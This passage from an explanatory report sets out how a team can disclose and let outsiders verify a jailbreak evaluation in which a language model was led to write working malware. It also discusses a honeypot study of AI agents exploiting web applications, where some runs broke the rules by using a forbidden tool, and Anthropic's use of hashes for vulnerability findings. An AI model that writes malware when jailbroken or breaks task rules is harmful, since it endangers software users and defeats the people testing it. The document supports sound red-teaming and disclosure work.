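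On day 1 the team writes to the model developer. It groups the 120 successful prompts by method and gives the 30% attack success rate, explaining that this counts only code that did harm. It cuts the exploits for unpatched flaws from the five transcripts and asks the developer to restrict access to the originals in its logs. The developer gets 30 days to respond before the team publishes the model's name and results. The team doesn't promise to wait until the jailbreak stops working, because the developer may never block every version of it.

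The team sends security companies samples of the generic scripts in the first week, with a note saying who made them and why, so that nobody mistakes them for a criminal's work. It sends detection rules for each of the five exploits once the vendor's users have a fix. No copy has appeared online, but the team keeps the reporting addresses of the main code-sharing sites with its storage records in case it needs to have one removed.

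If the paper is due before all the vendors have finished their fixes, the team publishes only the number of unpatched exploits, as planned. It names each flaw once most users of the affected product have installed the fix. It never names the flaw in the abandoned program, because some people will keep using the program despite the warning.

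## Letting others check the results without publishing the code

The hypothetical team reports that 120 of its 400 jailbreak attempts produced working malware, but most readers will never see that malware. They may want to check whether the team counted correctly, whether the stored payloads work, or whether repeating the test would give a similar result, and each check requires different materials.

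| Check | What the checker needs | What it can uncover | What the team can keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the reported figures | A record of each attempt, and the scripts that turn the records into results | Mistakes in counting, statistics or exclusions | Prompts, payloads and transcripts |
| Confirming that the stored payloads work | The payloads, the test environment and the definition of success | Code that the team wrongly scored as working | Prompts |
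| Repeating the experiment | The prompts, the exact model and settings, and the testing and scoring software | Results that arose by chance or from a flaw in the original test | The original payloads |

### Why repeating the experiment may fail

Repeating the experiment depends least on the original team's honesty, because the checker produces new outputs. But if the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change the safeguards or withdraw the model at any time, and reporting a jailbreak makes this more likely. If the developer blocks the invented team's prompts, a later test will find fewer successes even if the original count of 120 was correct.

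Other researchers need access to the model to repeat the experiment, even if everything else has been preserved. They can rebuild the targets that Lee and Brumley packaged for ExploitBench, for example, but they can't repeat the 18 exploits by Mythos Preview without that model. A team that tests a downloadable model can record the hash of the model file so that others can run exactly the same one.

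Even then, a repeat won't match exactly, because a model's answers vary. If the true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, two runs of 400 attempts can differ by about six percentage points through chance alone.

Once a hosted model is no longer available, the stored outputs may be the only evidence left. A checker can score them again, as Dingeto and Leeney did for AgentRedBench, their test of attacks on AI agents. They gave 178 stored attempts to a second judge model from another company, without running the agents again. The two judges agreed in 92% of cases on whether the attack had done harm. The original judge found harm in 92 attempts and the new one in 100, so the original scores were, if anything, slightly low. But rescoring can correct only the scores, and would not reveal whether somebody had altered the outputs.

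### What the honeypot paper lets outsiders check

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a November 2026 paper by Roh, Ryu and colleagues, shows how much a team can let others check while withholding its exploits. The team tested a honeypot, a set of decoys for attracting attackers, as a defense for websites. A language model read each web application's source code and planned fake pages and passwords. When a visitor used a decoy or attacked a page the model had marked as risky, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

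Roh and colleagues' AI attackers produced working exploits, the same kind of dangerous material that jailbreak evaluations can leave, though the study was not about jailbreaks. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 attacked 40 applications with known flaws and compromised 26 without the honeypot and five with it. The other two experiments used ARTEX, an attack program that directs several AI agents. Without the honeypot, ARTEX compromised 20 of the same 40 applications and 15 of 20 in a new set. With the honeypot, it compromised none in either set, although nine of the 40 applications had no valid run. Many of its exploits still worked, but only on the isolated copies.

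Roh and colleagues plan to release the 20 new tasks with their evaluators (the programs that check whether an attack succeeded), the testing software, the honeypot plans and a result file for each run. They will withhold the attackers' full transcripts and command logs, which contain working attacks, and the reference exploits, which show that each new task is solvable. They had not yet released the code and data when they wrote the paper.

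| Claim | What outsiders could check after the release | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX compromised no defended application | The counts and statistics, from the record of each run | That the records match the withheld transcripts |
| The excluded runs broke the rules | The code of the scanner that looked for cheating | What the scanner found in the withheld logs |
| The 20 new tasks are solvable | The tasks, by building them and writing new exploits | That the reference exploits worked |
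| ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 runs | The number of runs with that label | That the labels fit what ARTEX wrote |
| The honeypot stopped most attacks by Opus 4.8 | The statistics, from published totals | The outcome of every single run |

Readers can already check some of the arithmetic, because the paper lists the outcome of every ARTEX run. In the new set, for example, ARTEX compromised 15 applications without a honeypot but not with one, and the reverse never happened. If the honeypot made no difference, each of these 15 results would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all 15 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.00006, which matches the figure in the paper.

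The exclusions are harder to check. On the 40 older applications, Roh and colleagues discarded seven runs against the basic honeypot because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool. Outsiders will get the scanner that flagged such runs, but not the logs it searched. The main result here doesn't depend on whether the exclusions were justified, because ARTEX failed to compromise the real application in the discarded runs too. A jailbreak team can reassure readers in the same way by reporting its success rate with and without the excluded attempts.

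The labels require more trust. A language model helped decide, in a single pass, whether ARTEX had believed each planted secret, and no second person coded the runs independently. A reader who disagrees with a label would need the withheld text to challenge it.

Withholding the reference exploits matters for only a few of the tasks. All 20 use publicly known flaws from 2017 to 2023, so a skilled outsider could write new exploits for them. But on four tasks, ARTEX never succeeded on either the real application or the copy, so the reference exploits are the only evidence in the paper that those tasks are solvable.

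Most outsiders probably can't repeat the experiment exactly. Criminals and spies began using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026, and its author withdrew it in October. Roh and colleagues kept a copy but won't share it. ARTEX also carried information from one task to the next, so its results may depend on the order of the tasks. Outsiders can still test a different attacker against the same honeypot, which would be a useful new experiment. But if the new attacker got through, they couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or the new attacker was better.

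The invented team can publish a similar set of records, with one line for each of its 400 attempts. Each line gives the date, the exact model version, whether the model refused, whether the code ran and whether the harmful effect occurred. Readers can then recalculate the 30% success rate, or count all code that ran as a success and see how much the rate rises. They still have to trust the team's report that each harmful effect occurred, unless someone independent runs the payloads.

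### Checking payloads in private

#### Reviewers and outside laboratories

If a conference wants its reviewers to see withheld payloads, a reviewer can pick some for the team to run during a video call, so that the team doesn't have to upload them. This catches honest mistakes, but the team controls the machine and could fake the result. A visit to the laboratory would be more convincing, but it would identify reviewers, who are usually anonymous. Readers also learn only that an unnamed reviewer was satisfied.

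An independent laboratory can run the payloads on its own machines and publish a signed result. The team should vet the laboratory like any other applicant and let it publish an unfavourable result as freely as a favourable one. The report should state how many payloads the laboratory received, who selected them and how many failed.

Anthropic (2026) has outside firms check the software flaws that its models find. By 2 November 2026, six security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these findings, reproducing each one themselves, and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94%. That is much better evidence than a model's own assessment. But Anthropic engaged the firms, and it acknowledges that they may have misjudged some findings. The 94% figure also shouldn't be applied to everything Anthropic has reported, because it had sent another 3,225 findings directly to software maintainers without this check.

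#### Servers that return only scores

A test server can run dangerous material and return only a score, much as AgentRedBench (Dingeto and Leeney) does. Published versions of AgentRedBench never change, so two systems scored on the same version faced the same scenarios. But outsiders have to trust the scoring, because they never see the attacks.

The grader in ExploitBench is easier to trust because anyone can inspect its code. To test whether an exploit can read memory that should be out of reach, the grader puts a new random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats such tests with memory arranged differently, so an exploit can't pass by returning a stored answer. It then reports only which abilities the exploit demonstrated.

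This method works when one party writes the exploit and another controls the random number. If the invented team ran such a server for its own payloads, it could read the number and return it. An outside laboratory would have to run the server to make the scores convincing.

#### Harmless stand-in tasks

A team can also publish harmless tasks that use the same testing software. For example, a stand-in program might write an agreed word to an empty test folder instead of encrypting files. Readers can run this program to check whether the software records a success, and a program that does nothing to check whether it records a failure.

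Roh and colleagues did something similar to check that their evaluator could detect a compromise of a defended application. They set up 20 of the applications without an attacker and submitted answers themselves. The evaluator rejected empty answers and secrets from the isolated copy, and accepted the real application's secret. All 166 checks gave the expected result.

Stand-ins test the measuring equipment but not the payloads. They also test the model's safeguards poorly, because a model that agrees to write code that saves a word to a folder might refuse to write ransomware.

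### Publishing hashes in advance

A team can publish a file's hash to show that it had the file on a certain date, without revealing the file. Later, the team gives the file to a checker, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under a modern hash function. Security specialists call this "dropping a hash", according to the website Kalzumeus, which recommends posting the hash somewhere widely read where nobody can edit it.

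The match doesn't show that the file works, that a language model wrote it or that the team described it accurately. A hash of a broken script looks like a hash of working ransomware. A team could also publish hundreds of hashes and later open only those that support its claims, so readers need to know how many it published and what happened to the rest.

Short records need more protection than a hash alone. If a team hashes a line that contains only "attempt 304, success", anyone can hash the line with each possible result and see which hash matches. Adding a long random string to the line before hashing prevents this, as long as the team saves the string and shares it only with the checker.

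#### Anthropic's hashes for Mythos Preview

Anthropic used hashes in April 2026 when it announced what Mythos Preview could do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. They therefore described several attacks only in general terms and published 15 hashes, eight of proofs of concept and seven of written reports. They promised to publish each hashed document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

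The hashes prevent Anthropic from later passing off a more impressive document as the original. They do little to support the claims until someone opens the documents, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even a genuine file may prove less than a reader expects. For example, one hash covers a proof of concept for a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, but according to the article, Mythos Preview could not turn that flaw into a working exploit.

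Anthropic published the hashes on its own website, which it can edit, and it changed the page two days later to update the list of authors. A copy that somebody else saved at the time is therefore firmer evidence of the date than the page itself.

Anthropic now keeps a much larger public list of hashes, with 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic takes the date beside each entry from its own records, and that date may be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so independent copies matter here too. Entries open when the time allowed for a fix runs out. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened that time in November from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

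Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash on the list covers a written report, which contains a second hash, of the proof-of-concept code. Anthropic can therefore publish the report and keep the code private. If it later gives the code to a checker, the checker can use the second hash to test whether the code matches the file named in the report. This method would suit a jailbreak team, but Anthropic's reports include steps for reproducing the flaw, and the team would have to leave such steps out of any record it means to publish.

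Opening the entries has helped outsiders find problems they could not have found from the hashes alone. The security company VulnCheck found that maintainers seemed to have patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found these flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else. A hash can prove that Anthropic had a report by a certain date, but not that Anthropic was the first to find the flaw.

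### Auditing the 120 successes

An outside auditor can test the invented team's main claim without running all 120 payloads. The audit has to take place before peer review ends, because the team then deletes 80 of its generic scripts. It has four steps:

1. The team lists all 400 attempts with their results and the hash of each payload, adds a random string, and publishes one hash of the whole list.
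2. The auditor receives the list, checks it against the published hash, and draws 26 of the 120 claimed successes at random.
3. The team hands over those 26 payloads, and the auditor checks each one against its hash on the list.
4. The auditor runs each payload in a fresh copy of the test environment and records whether the harmful effect occurs.

The auditor should bring a clean computer to the team's laboratory and leave its disk there afterwards. The five exploits for unpatched flaws shouldn't leave the building, and the sample has a 71% chance of including at least one of them.

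Suppose 12 of the 120 claimed successes are false and 108 are genuine. The auditor misses the problem only if all 26 payloads in the sample are genuine. The first has a 108/120 chance of being genuine. If it is, 107 genuine payloads remain among 119, so the second has a 107/119 chance, and so on down to 83/95 for the last. Multiplying all 26 fractions gives a probability of about 0.045 that the auditor misses the problem.

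The same calculation is shorter with C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k items from n:

chance of finding at least one false success = 1 − C(108,26)/C(120,26) ≈ 1 − 0.045 ≈ 0.95

This formula assumes that the auditor never draws the same payload twice. If repeats were possible, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94%. The number of false successes matters much more:

| False successes among the 120 | Chance that a sample of 26 includes at least one |
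|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 12 | 95% |

A clean sample therefore lets the auditor say with 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of the 120 payloads fail. At least 109 would then work, which supports a success rate of at least 27%, slightly below the reported 30%. If one payload in the sample fails, the team can't just remove it and keep the rest of its result, because one failure in 26 suggests four or five among the 120. The auditor should then test more payloads or all of them.

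The auditor must choose the sample after the team has published the hashes. If the team knew the 26 numbers first, it could repair or replace any of those payloads that were broken and then compute the hashes. The audit would find no problems, even if many of the other 94 were broken. Once the hashes are public, a changed payload no longer matches its hash. The team must not choose the sample itself, because it could pick the payloads it trusts most. To show that nobody steered the choice, both sides can agree in advance to derive the numbers from a future public lottery draw.

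This audit checks only for false successes. A team that wanted the model to look safe might record some successes as failures, so the auditor should also test some of the 280 failures. The hashes also can't show that the team made only 400 attempts or that the model wrote the payloads. The model developer's logs could help verify both, if the developer still has them and lets the auditor compare them with the team's list.
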